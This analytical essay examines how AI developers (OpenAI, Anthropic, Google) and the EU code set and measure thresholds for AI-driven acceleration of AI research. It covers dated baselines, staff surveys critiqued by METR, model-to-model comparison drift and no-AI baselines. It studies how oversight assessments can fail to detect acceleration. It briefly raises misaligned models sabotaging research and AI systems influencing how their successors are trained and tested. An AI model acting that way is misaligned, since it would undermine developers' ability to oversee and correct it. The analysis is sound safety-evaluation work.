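Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all used fixed baselines for weapons risks, but only OpenAI also fixed its baseline for researchers. Anthropic's 2025 policy compared the help a model gives an attacker with the help available from "2023-level online resources". OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for its High level in biology and chemistry, and Google uses a world without generative AI.

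OpenAI's clause uses the 2024 column of the table as the standard. If agents do 30 hours of the work in a researcher's 2024 week, those hours count towards the threshold regardless of how the researcher now spends the freed time. Like any fixed baseline, the clause also keeps the standard from drifting.

However, to make the comparison, OpenAI would need a record of how its researchers divided their time in 2024, and preferably a sample of real tasks with the time each one took. It would also need to know which AI tools they already had. Then it would have to estimate how much more those researchers would have achieved with a good engineer each, perhaps by comparing past projects that had engineering support with similar ones that did not. Finally, it would have to separate AI's contribution from other changes since then, such as the growth in computing power. People who joined after 2024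 are a further problem, because they have no 2024 baseline at OpenAI.

Some of these records may not exist. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but it began tracking that number in January 2025, just after the baseline year ended. It could probably use its archives to reconstruct how much code people wrote. How they spent their weeks would be harder to reconstruct, since few people can remember that accurately two years later. A company that wants a dated baseline should therefore collect the records during the baseline year.

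OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California and EU rules, also uses a human baseline without a date. It has three tiers for the risk of losing control of a model. The definition of the second tier includes an impact "broadly equivalent to an expert human executing complex, sustained tasks". OpenAI does not specify whether the expert has AI tools. An expert using the agents of 2026 is a much higher standard than the same person working alone, and that standard will keep rising as the agents improve.

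### How OpenAI applied the High level to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI concluded in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, that Astra was below the High level for self-improvement. It rated the model High for biology and chemistry and Critical for cybersecurity.

The evidence on self-improvement came from five sets of tests, which OpenAI had introduced with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because the older tests were becoming too easy for models. The test closest to daily research uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments that took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05 per cent, or 32 of the 41, a clear improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol but below the score that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. In the other tests, models write fast low-level code for OpenAI's hardware, speed up the training of a small language model, improve an existing open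 model within five hours, and solve 72 problems in the style of machine-learning competitions.

Fixed tasks like these have the clear advantage of staying the same when the job changes. The 41 bugs will be as hard next year as they were when researchers first fixed them. But the tasks test what a model can do, whereas OpenAI defines the High level by the model's effect on its researchers. A model could miss nine of the 41 bugs and still help as much as a mid-career engineer, who would probably miss some too. It could also fix all of them and help much less, if debugging were a small part of the work. OpenAI expects debugging to be an early sign of growing research ability, which is plausible, but it hasn't shown what score on these tests would correspond to an engineer's help.

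Three days later, OpenAI published the figures on its research staff, which bear more directly on that question. By mid-August, its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at list prices. OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

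An intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer, so the two announcements are compatible. But the High level depends on impact, and several interns per researcher might have the same impact as one engineer. The published figures don't show whether they do. An agent's working day measures how long it ran, not what it achieved, and a person had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four- to eight-hour range. The threshold requires comparing what researchers produce now with what they produced in 2024, and neither publication does this.

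For Astra, the answer made little practical difference. The only safeguard OpenAI lists for the High level of self-improvement is a security standard that Astra already had to meet because of its biological capabilities. The timing of the finding matters more, because the High level is OpenAI's cue to invest in safety before the Critical level, and a late finding could delay that work.

### How Anthropic applied the entry-level test

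Anthropic was finding AI R&D-4 hard to rule out by the time it released Claude Opus 4.5. At that launch, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that it had judged the next such model, Claude Opus 4.6, to be below the threshold. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published the model's sabotage risk report the same day.

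This was a sensible way to handle a borderline case. The main extra requirement at AI R&D-4 was to make a case about the risks of misaligned models, and Anthropic did much of that work without first settling whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. A developer that is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold can often reasonably act as though it has, especially if the required safeguard is an analysis rather than a halt to development.

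The assessment was subjective because Opus 4.6 and its predecessors did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that high scores no longer ruled anything out. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff instead. Later that month, it used the same survey in its February 2026 Risk Report to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field.

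METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, before METR's review of the mid-July models, gives details of the survey. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an "L4", Anthropic's grade for an entry-level researcher, within three months and with modest improvements to the tools and software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

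Eleven of the 16 chose that answer. Anthropic contacted the other five and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR dropped this objection from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

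Anthropic's explanation for the five answers suggests that the shifting meaning of the job was already a problem. If some staff had an easier or different threshold in mind, they did not share one idea of what an entry-level researcher does. A dated list of tasks would have given all 16 the same job to judge.

### What the survey could and could not show

METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its most serious criticism of the questionnaire was that someone who saw a 1 per cent chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher would choose the same lowest answer as someone who saw a 45 per cent chance. Even if all 16 respondents had chosen that answer from the start, the result would have been compatible with a risk close to one in two. That might satisfy a rule requiring only that a model be "unlikely" to cross the threshold, but it can't support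 a claim that the risk is very low. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people enter any percentage.

The small sample was a lesser problem. If Anthropic had picked 16 people at random and none of them thought the model could do the job, up to about 17 per cent of all staff could still have thought so, at 95 per cent confidence. Before the follow-up, 31 per cent of respondents had not chosen the lowest answer.

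Following up with only one group also biases the result. Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk, so it could not catch mistakes that understated the risk, such as someone choosing the lowest option after misreading the question. People may also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation than on a form. METR rated this a minor issue because the summaries it saw showed no sign of strong pressure.

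The survey's wording may have influenced answers in the same direction. Its title referred to ASL-4, the next tier of Anthropic's safeguards, and staff read in the introduction that their answers would be a main input to ruling ASL-4 in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and a clear account of how long each person had used the model.

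People are poor judges of how AI affects their own work, as METR's trial with software developers showed, and better survey wording would not change that. METR especially doubted that staff who had spent little time with a new model could estimate the most it might do with better tools. Surveys may still help identify which parts of the job a model fails at, because respondents can give examples that others can check, but they are much weaker as the main evidence that a model is below a threshold.

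METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk from Opus 4.6. It relied on its own tests and on the absence, months after release, of credible reports that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed. The absence of such reports was reasonable evidence in May, but Anthropic did not have it when it had to decide in February, and a developer can't rely on it for the next model. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, though it did not ask for any redactions.

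### Acceleration before full automation

METR's broadest objection applies to all job-based thresholds. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research. METR replied that AI could speed up progress dramatically before it automated everything. For example, progress could be many times faster if AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

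The hypothetical researcher's week shows how this could happen. The 2026 model takes over 30 of the 40 hours in the 2024 job, leaving ten, so one person could in principle do four such jobs at once. That would increase research labour fourfold without fully automating any job. By Redwood Research's formula, doubling the rate of AI progress takes about 5.3 times the labour. AI would reach that point after taking over about 81 per cent of the work (1 − 1/5.3), if its share took no human time and people spent all the time they saved on more of the same research. In practice, people would spend some of that time checking the AI's work, so the necessary share would be higher, though still below 100 per cent.

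This casts doubt on the order of Anthropic's old levels. AI R&D-4 was supposed to come before AI R&D-5, but the last fifth of a junior researcher's job might be the hardest part to automate. If so, a laboratory could double its rate of progress while its models still failed the entry-level test, and developers could not rely on the lower threshold as an early warning of the higher one.

OpenAI's High level avoids this problem because it counts partial help, so a model can reach it without being able to replace anyone. Anthropic and Google address the problem by pairing their tests of full replacement with a separate threshold for the pace of progress. METR also recommended watching for earlier signs of acceleration, such as changes in algorithmic efficiency or in spending on the various inputs to AI R&D. A company can track both without defining an entry-level researcher.

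## Comparing each model with the last one assessed

A developer with poor records of 2018, or of how its researchers spent their time in 2024, can still compare a new model with an older one. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use such comparisons to decide when a model needs a new assessment, and EU rules use them to decide how much scrutiny a developer can skip for a model. A poor choice of earlier model can hide acceleration even if the threshold is well written, because the developer may never start the assessment that would reveal it.

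### Google's check on new versions

Google fully assesses each new frontier model before its first release outside the company, except for small, low-risk releases. It counts versions as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. For later versions, usually produced by another round of post-training (refinement after the main run), Google first makes a quicker comparison with the last version it fully assessed. It looks at general benchmark scores and facts such as the version's size, and may add short forms of its tests for dangerous capabilities. It reopens the full assessment if the new version is materially better and the improvement could undermine Google's reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

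Google is right to compare each new version with the last one it assessed, because ten small updates then count as one large one. A new training run gets a full assessment anyway, so drift can build up only among versions from a single run.

The check has two weaknesses. First, Google alone decides whether an improvement is material, and it does not promise to tell anyone about versions it judged too similar to assess again. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's team, welcomes the clearer process but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. Second, the check covers only external releases, so a version used only by Google's own researchers could speed up their AI R&D considerably without triggering it.

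### Anthropic's rule and the choice of earlier model

Anthropic explicitly covers internal models. Once it concludes that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from automated research than every model it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, mentions two internal models from the company's August 2026 Risk Report that it has no plans to release.

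Anthropic has changed which models it compares a new public release with. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, describes the earlier rule, which required a separate analysis of any model "significantly more capable" than those in the last Risk Report. Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic compares the new model with every model whose risks it has analysed in public, including in a system card. Since the company publishes a system card with each release, each release can now raise the baseline for the next. A series of modest improvements might never trigger the rule, even if the last model was far more capable than any in the latest Risk Report.

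This has probably made little difference so far. Anthropic discusses in each system card how the new model changes the latest Risk Report, and it publishes a new Risk Report every three to six months. But a company that met only the minimum requirement would be following a much weaker rule than it was in April.

Anthropic's releases in the summer of 2026 show how the choice of earlier model can change the result. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the same model with stricter safeguards, came out in June. Sonnet 5 followed on 30 June, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes it as an upgrade to Sonnet 4.6 that does not advance the company's capability frontier. Opus 5 came out on 24 July. It was presumably a clear improvement on Sonnet 5, the last model released, but not on the best earlier model, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 judges it no more capable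 overall than Fable 5.

A developer that always compared a new model with the last release would therefore get a false alarm whenever a large model followed a small one. Requiring a model to exceed all earlier ones avoids this, but it amounts to comparing the model with the strongest of them, so it still misses a series of small gains from one release to the next. The developer can detect the total of those gains only by continuing to compare new releases with the last assessed model, or by reporting the new model's lead over each earlier one separately.

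### The EU provision on similar models

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies that sign it to fully assess their most advanced models before putting them on the EU market. If a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, the company does not have to bring in independent evaluators, publish a summary of its report on the model, or update that report every six months.

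A model qualifies only if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question. Its scores on all relevant light benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. There must be no known difference between the models that could materially raise the risk, and the company must leave a safety margin for uncertainty.

This is stricter than comparing capability index scores in that the newer model has to pass on every benchmark separately, so a weak result on one cannot hide a gain on another. But a benchmark cannot show that the newer model is better if both score close to 100 per cent. The code calls for state-of-the-art benchmarks, which helps only if someone keeps producing harder ones.

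The clause most open to drift lets companies disregard minor capability increases that do not materially raise the risk. Ignoring one such increase is harmless, but if each model could then serve as the reference for the next, ten increases of 2 per cent would compound to about 22 per cent.

The code seems to prevent this. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, and the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules, must have received the report. A model that skipped parts of the assessment because it resembled an older one would not appear to qualify, so the next model would have to be compared with the older one too. The wording leaves some room for argument, and it would help if the AI Office confirmed this reading. Models on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 can serve as references without a full assessment, but this exception is of little use to leading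 developers now because their new models are far more capable than those of mid-2025.

### How small steps add up

Suppose each release makes research 15 per cent faster than the previous one did, and the developer reassesses a model when it is at least 25 per cent ahead of the reference.

| Release | Total since the start | Against the last release | Against the last assessed model | New assessment under the second comparison |
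|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 | No |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.15 | 1.32 | Yes |
| 3 | 1.52 | 1.15 | 1.15 | No |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.15 | 1.32 | Yes |
| 5 | 2.01 | 1.15 | 1.15 | No |
| 6 | 2.31 | 1.15 | 1.32 | Yes |

If the developer compares each model with the last release, the rule never triggers a reassessment, even though research is going at 1.15⁵ = 2.01 times its original pace after five releases. If the developer compares each model with the last one assessed, the rule triggers a reassessment at the second release. That model becomes the new reference, so the rule triggers reassessments again at the fourth and sixth releases.

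Reopening the assessment limits the drift only if the developer then checks whether research has passed a fixed threshold, such as twice the original pace, because that counts every gain since the start. If the developer instead asks whether the model speeds up research much more than the last assessed one did, the answer will always be "about a third more", even at the twentieth release.

Even if the developer asks the right question, it finds out late that research has passed the line of 2. Research passes it at the fifth release, but that model is only 15 per cent ahead of the last one assessed, so the developer does not reassess until the sixth, at 2.31. After an assessment, research can speed up by almost another 25 per cent before the rule requires a new one. To be sure of acting before an unassessed model passes 2, the developer must set a warning line at 1.6 (2 ÷ 1.25) and act as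 soon as an assessment finds a total that high. In the example, it would act at the fourth release, one release before research passes 2.

Google has warning lines of this kind, which it calls alert thresholds. It sets them slightly below its critical levels, partly because a model might reach a critical level before the next assessment. If a model sets off an alert but turns out to be far from the critical level, Google may update the alert threshold. This is reasonable, but the gap between the two levels has to stay at least as large as the biggest gain that can go unassessed. Moving the warning line in the example from 1.6 to 1.9 would bring back the late discovery.

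Google's full assessment compares a model with set capability levels instead of measuring how far it has moved since the last assessment. But the acceleration level for AI R&D refers to "historical rates" without dating them, so the baseline can still drift.

### What Anthropic's system cards carry over

Anthropic also judges each model against its threshold. In September, it concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold for the same two reasons as Mythos 5. Anthropic saw no sustained doubling in the pace of progress attributable to AI, and the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers. Repeating these reasons is legitimate because each tests the threshold directly and would no longer hold if the facts changed.

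Anthropic's confidence is harder to follow from one document to the next. In April, it held its conclusion about Mythos Preview with less confidence than for any earlier model. In August, it reported lower confidence than in previous reports, because its most concrete tests had become too easy and it was seeing early signs of possible acceleration. In September, it found Mythos 5.1 consistent with the August assessment. Readers can tell that confidence has fallen, but they would need a rough probability in each document to see how far it has fallen in total.

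An assessment can also rely on weak evidence from the previous one. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 members of staff. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50 per cent chance that it could after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it questioned the respondents further, as they had in its one-sided follow-up to the Opus 4.6 survey, but it did not do so this time. The survey was not Anthropic's main evidence for Mythos Preview, but the company discounted its result because of the doubtful result of that earlier follow-up.

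### Equal steps at a rising pace

In the example above, we assumed that the developer could measure how much each model speeds up research. In practice, most comparisons between models measure capability, and a difference in capability does not show how much faster research is going.

Three successive models might each improve capability by the same amount, the first after twelve months, the second after six and the third after three. Comparing each with the last model assessed would give the same result every time, even though the pace of progress had quadrupled. A similar pattern is quite likely when research accelerates, because developers will probably release models more often. If the pace of progress and the frequency of releases both double, the improvement from one model to the next stays the same size, and the acceleration is visible only in the release dates.

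### How errors build up

Small errors can hide drift even from a developer that multiplies all its steps together. If it understates each new model's speed relative to the last by 3 per cent, it measures each step as about 1.116 instead of 1.15, and after five releases its total is 1.73 instead of 2.01. Its total first passes 2 at the seventh release, when the true figure is 2.66.

A consistent bias like this could easily arise. When a new model appears, staff have had months to learn how to use the old one but only days with the new one, so the comparison favours the old one. By the time the next model arrives, staff have mastered the current one, so the comparison again favours the older model.

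Comparing a new model with an early version of the previous one can instead overstate the improvement. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and found that it generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview improved after that version, the result overstates the improvement from the finished Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.

Random errors partly cancel out, but the estimated total speed-up still becomes less certain with each release. If each step has an independent error of 10 per cent, the error after five steps is about 22 per cent (√5 × 10). A developer whose research had doubled in speed could easily measure a speed-up of anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.5 times.

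This growth is avoidable if the developer can use the same measure throughout. Let m₀ be the measurement for the first model, m₁ for the next, and so on. Multiplying the steps gives

(m₁/m₀) × (m₂/m₁) × (m₃/m₂) × (m₄/m₃) × (m₅/m₄) = m₅/m₀

When the gains between successive models are added up, the intermediate scores and their errors cancel, so the total is no more uncertain than a single step. Errors accumulate if the test changes between steps, because a model then has one score for the comparison with its predecessor and another for the comparison with its successor.

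Tests often change within months. In CoBench, an internal Anthropic test, a model must find the causes of real problems that the company's engineers have already solved. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5 but above Mythos 5. In an earlier run, Mythos 5 had scored below Mythos Preview, but Anthropic considers the two runs not directly comparable. The results therefore do not establish whether Mythos 5.1 is better at the task than Mythos Preview, which came out less than five months earlier. Anthropic also gives a fixed standard for CoBench, which avoids the need to compare runs. It thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 per cent.

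Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index handles changing tests better, because the company recalculates every model's score whenever it adds a new model. In September it scored Mythos 5 at 159.46, Opus 5 at 160.73 and Mythos 5.1 at 161.98. These gains of 1.27 and 1.25 points are much smaller than the 95 per cent interval for each model, which is between 9 and 11 points wide. The intervals probably overstate the uncertainty about the gains, since the models share many benchmarks and an unusual mix of tests would shift their scores together. But a rule that ignored any difference within the error bars would ignore both gains, and could miss a 10-point rise if it came in eight steps of this size.

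Opus 5 may be a minor example of this. In July, Anthropic described it as no more capable overall than Fable 5. In September, it called Opus 5 its "previous frontier" and placed it slightly above Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5. Both statements are consistent with the error bars, and nothing suggests that the difference was dangerous. But Anthropic first treated the difference as no advance, then used the slightly higher score as the baseline for judging Mythos 5.1.

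### What the comparison does well

Successive models are much easier to compare fairly than models released years apart. Anthropic ran the same research tasks on Mythos Preview and the earlier Opus 4.6. When asked to speed up the training of a language model, Opus 4.6 achieved an average speed-up of 34 times and Mythos Preview nearly 52 times. During the work, Anthropic found a fault that had limited how much text some models could handle at once, so it reran Opus 4.6 and corrected its scores, which it could hardly have done for a model from 2018.

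The two models need to be tested with the same tools as well as on the same tasks. In a task about optimising low-level code, Opus 4.6 reached a speed-up of 190 times with standard tools and Mythos Preview reached 399. But Opus 4.6 had reached 427 with experimental tools, so changing the tools made more difference than moving to a new generation of model.

Comparing a model with the last one assessed can still be informative after a test has become too easy to show that a model is safe. Anthropic could still measure how far Mythos Preview had advanced over Opus 4.6 on the automated research tasks that had no maximum score. It stopped reporting the tasks that had one because recent models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart.

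Comparing each model with the last one also reveals sudden jumps immediately. While Mythos Preview was still in training, early signs suggested it would be unusually capable, so Anthropic held its first 24-hour alignment review before making an early version widely available to its staff. A six-year average would have moved too little to prompt such a quick response.

Finally, comparison helps developers decide where to focus their testing. Anthropic may leave out expensive investigations, such as trials with human participants, for models that do not advance the frontier. The European Commission's code gives at least 20 working days as appropriate for most kinds of model test, and Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.1 less than six weeks after the one for Opus 5. Repeating every investigation for every release at that rate would keep testers permanently occupied and probably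 leave them less time for the models that most need their attention.

A comparison does not show how close the newer model is to a threshold. METR found its results consistent with Mythos 5 being a roughly normal advance, but its tasks were too easy to put an upper limit on what the model could do. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, but it needed more time, tests and information to be more confident.

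### Keeping a running total

The most useful fix is to also record each new model's total lead over one well-studied anchor model, alongside the usual comparison with the previous model. The developer should measure that lead directly for as long as possible, because multiplying the gains from each model to the next lets errors accumulate. Direct measurement requires keeping the anchor model, its tools and the original tests in working order.

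Eventually the tests will become too easy. Before retiring them, the developer should run three or four older models on the replacements to check whether they all give a similar conversion from the old scores to the new. If only one model were run on both sets of tests, an unusual result for that model would distort every later total.

A running total of the small comparisons is a comparison with a fixed baseline, the anchor model, so it has the same strengths and weaknesses as any other fixed baseline.

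The developer should also repeat the full assessment at set intervals, whether or not a comparison triggers one. Better tools, more computing power for each task or more experienced users can make an existing model more effective without a new release. The European Commission's code lists the first two among the reasons for updating a report, and it generally requires an update at least every six months for a company's most capable models. In its October 2024 policy, which also had a trigger based on effective compute, Anthropic extended the maximum interval between assessments from three months to six because frequent testing had left too little time for thorough tests and better methods.

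If the developer in the example released a model every six weeks, a six-month limit between assessments would allow four releases, and research would speed up by 75 per cent in that time. A three-month limit would allow two releases and a gain of 32 per cent. A suitable rule for this developer would require a full assessment every three months, or sooner if a model was 25 per cent ahead of the last one assessed. It would also require the developer to start preparing its stronger safeguards once the running total reached 1.6.

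## Estimating the pace of progress without AI's help

A developer that finds its research running faster than in 2024, or faster than when it last assessed a model, can't tell from that alone how much AI contributed. It may have bought more chips, hired more people or found a better way to train models. It needs an estimate of how fast the research would have gone without AI's help to isolate AI's contribution. Anthropic built such an estimate into its threshold in 2026, and the current wording took effect on 8 July.

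### The test clause by clause

Anthropic will conclude that "dramatic acceleration" has occurred if it observes or expects aggregate AI capabilities to progress at twice the no-AI pace, and also at twice the fastest extended pace it has seen without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, computing power or general productivity. If P is the present pace, N the no-AI pace and H the fastest extended pace of the past, the numerical part of the test is

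P/N ≥ 2 and P/H ≥ 2

Both ratios have to reach 2, so whichever reference is higher decides the result.

"Double" refers to the rate of compound growth. In Anthropic's illustration, training compute grows 3-fold in a year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling that rate would fit two ordinary years of growth into one, which is roughly 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold. If training compute kept growing 3-fold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one (3³ = 27). Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress would have to speed up 2.5 to 3 times. The 2.5 figure follows if algorithms account for two thirds of normal progress, as in Redwood Research's formula, instead of half.

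The word "expect" allows Anthropic to act on a forecast. "Extended" means that the past pace must cover at least three model generations, so one unusually fast generation can't determine the threshold alone. Suppose five equally spaced generations advanced at paces of 1, 1, 3, 1 and 1. If Anthropic could use the best single generation as H, research would have to reach a pace of 6 to meet the test. The best average over three generations is 1.67, so the required pace is 3.33.

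However, Anthropic does not define a generation. Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all came out within five months, so if each counts as a generation, an extended period can be very short. The policy also sets no minimum length for the present doubling, although in practice Anthropic has looked for a sustained one.

The historical baseline depends on when AI began contributing significantly to research. If AI was still contributing little when progress sped up in 2024, those fast years belong in the baseline and raise the threshold. Later bursts of progress could also raise it. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it interviewed the people behind the model's unusually large gains and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Three such generations in a row would have become the new H, and later models would have had to double it. Mistakenly attributing AI-driven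 gains to humans would therefore hide one acceleration and make the next harder to detect.

The requirement about automation seems partly redundant, because if progress is going at twice the no-AI pace, AI must account for at least half of it. But Anthropic also requires that a continuation of the trend "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration". The April wording was that it "could" do so, which is much easier to satisfy.

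### When the two comparisons disagree

The table shows three hypothetical laboratories. Each had a past pace of 1, and nobody's AI contributed to that.

| What changed | No-AI pace now | Actual pace now | Ratio to the past | Ratio to the no-AI pace | Doubling under version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes up for a slowdown elsewhere | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
| More chips and staff, no gain from AI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | No |
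| AI doubles the pace, all else equal | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes |

The laboratory with more chips and staff would have crossed a threshold based only on past progress. It does not cross Anthropic's, and the automation requirement would also rule it out. This makes sense if the aim is to detect a feedback loop, since spending on chips does not generate more money for chips in the way that better AI may produce better AI. But capable models still arrive twice as fast, so anyone worried mainly about speed needs a separate threshold for it.

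In the laboratory with the slowdown, AI is responsible for half of all progress, yet the observed pace is the same as before. This laboratory would have met the doubling requirement under Anthropic's April wording, which compared progress only with the pace without AI. Anthropic added the historical comparison in July to exclude such cases.

### Why Anthropic does not count a steady pace

Anthropic reasons that a constant or slowing pace gives little reason to expect explosive progress. If AI's growing help has so far only offset a slowdown in the other drivers of progress, the two might keep offsetting each other, and progress would continue at the same pace. The company wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which would not look like steady progress. A steady pace also leaves people as much time as before to test models and build safeguards.

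The argument depends on the balance lasting, and Anthropic states it conditionally. It is strongest when the slowdown comes from ideas becoming harder to find, because used-up ideas do not come back. A chip shortage, however, can end. If the shortage halved the no-AI pace from 1 to 0.5 and AI doubled whatever pace remained, the laboratory's pace would rise from 1 to 2 as soon as new chips were running, even if its AI had not improved. If AI instead added a fixed 0.5, the pace would rise only to 1.5. Multiplication is probably closer to the truth, since in the usual formulas faster researchers get more out of extra computing power.

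The historical ratio can also miss growing dependence on AI. Suppose the actual pace of progress stays at 1 for three years while the no-AI pace falls from 1 to 0.75, then 0.5, then 0.25. AI's share of progress rises from zero to three quarters and the ratio to the no-AI pace rises to 4, but the historical ratio stays at 1. By then the laboratory could hardly do without its AI systems if it came to distrust them. They would also be well placed to influence how it trains and tests their successors.

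Parts of Anthropic's policy cover these dangers. Whatever the pace of progress, a separate threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage. Each Risk Report must also cover any internal model that Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research at the report's coverage date. Since the acceleration test includes expected progress, Anthropic could count a jump in progress before it happened if it knew new chips were on order.

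To foresee the jump, though, the company would need to have been estimating the no-AI pace all along, even in years when the historical comparison had already shown whether the threshold was crossed. It would be sensible to publish both ratios in every Risk Report. Anthropic can reasonably decline to treat the laboratory with the slowdown as having crossed the threshold, but progress at twice the no-AI pace should still prompt some preparation.

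### Two meanings of "without AI"

The no-AI pace could mean the pace if the company switched off its AI tools tomorrow, or the pace if AI had never helped with research. The two differ because researchers have already made some of the easier discoveries with AI's help.

Cotra's model, in which doubled progress takes perhaps a 10-fold speed-up of labour after several months, gives a sense of the gap. The pace of algorithmic progress in this model varies with the square root of labour. Take the case where algorithms are improving at 2.5 times their old pace, enough to double progress overall. Removing a 10-fold speed-up of labour divides that pace by √10, or about 3.16, and leaves 0.79 of the old one. With Redwood Research's weights of two thirds for algorithms and one third for training compute, the total no-AI pace is

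⅔ × 0.79 + ⅓ ≈ 0.86

The ratio to the no-AI pace is then about 2.3. If AI had never helped, the easier discoveries would still be available, so the no-AI pace would be faster and the ratio would be 2. The constants are rough guesses, but the first ratio is clearly larger, and the gap widens the longer AI's help continues.

Anthropic's wording could mean either the pace after switching AI off or the pace in a world where AI never helped. This ambiguity matters less because Anthropic also compares progress with the historical pace, so a no-AI pace that has fallen below the historical one no longer decides the result. A developer that used the no-AI pace alone would have to choose between the two meanings. The pace after switching AI off measures how dependent the company has become on AI, while the pace in a world where AI never helped is the better measure of how much AI has accelerated progress.

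### What METR's developer trials found

The obvious way to measure what AI contributes is to run an experiment in which some people work without it. METR has run two with software developers. In one, between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in their own projects, and METR chose at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

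In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with 57 developers, 10 of whom had been in the first trial, covering more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories (METR, 2026). Developers described each task in advance, METR randomly assigned it to be done with or without AI, and the developers recorded how long it took. With AI, tasks took the 10 returning developers 18 per cent less time (interval: 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and the 47 newcomers 4 per cent less time (interval: 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

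The returning developers' result implies that they worked about 1.22 times as fast with AI. If AI sped up all research labour in an AI company by the same amount, progress would be only about 8 per cent faster than without AI, according to Redwood Research's formula. But METR does not trust the result, and neither interval rules out that AI made no difference.

Developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which caused problems for METR's study. Some declined to take part, and METR probably made this worse by cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI.

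Suppose ten tasks take ten hours each by hand, and AI cuts seven of them to nine hours each and the other three to one hour each. AI reduces the total from 100 hours to 66, a saving of 34 per cent. If a developer leaves the three tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, the measured saving falls to 10 per cent.

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound for these developers. It also found that its time measurements had become unreliable, because people who leave an agent working on one task often start another. Some developers produced better documented code in one condition than in the other, so the hours recorded didn't always cover the same work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable", though METR still judges that the newer models speed developers up materially. The group without AI therefore stopped providing a reliable baseline at about the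 time AI began to make a difference.

### Keeping a group that works without AI

METR considered several fixes to its study design in February 2026. The one closest to a lasting comparison group would assign people instead of tasks, so that each participant used AI for everything or for nothing and couldn't hold back particular tasks. But METR expected even more people to refuse to join such a trial, and the design is worse at detecting an effect because developers differ so widely. Short, intense experiments with higher pay might work better. The Decoder reports that METR later said comparing the same researchers with and without AI would be hard to organise but extremely informative.

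An AI company could require staff to join a group that works without AI, which METR cannot do. But the group would not show the pace of progress without AI, because its members would still use code that colleagues had written with AI and build on results that AI had helped to find. The company could use the group to measure how much AI helps with an afternoon's debugging or perhaps a month's project, but the group could not separately train a frontier model to show when it would have arrived without AI.

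Lack of practice also distorts the comparison. Someone who has delegated all coding to AI for a year will be slow when they return to it, so AI will look more helpful than it would in a comparison with someone who had never stopped coding. Rotating staff through the no-AI group for a week at a time would spread the burden but would not solve this problem. At best, it would measure how much losing AI now would slow research.

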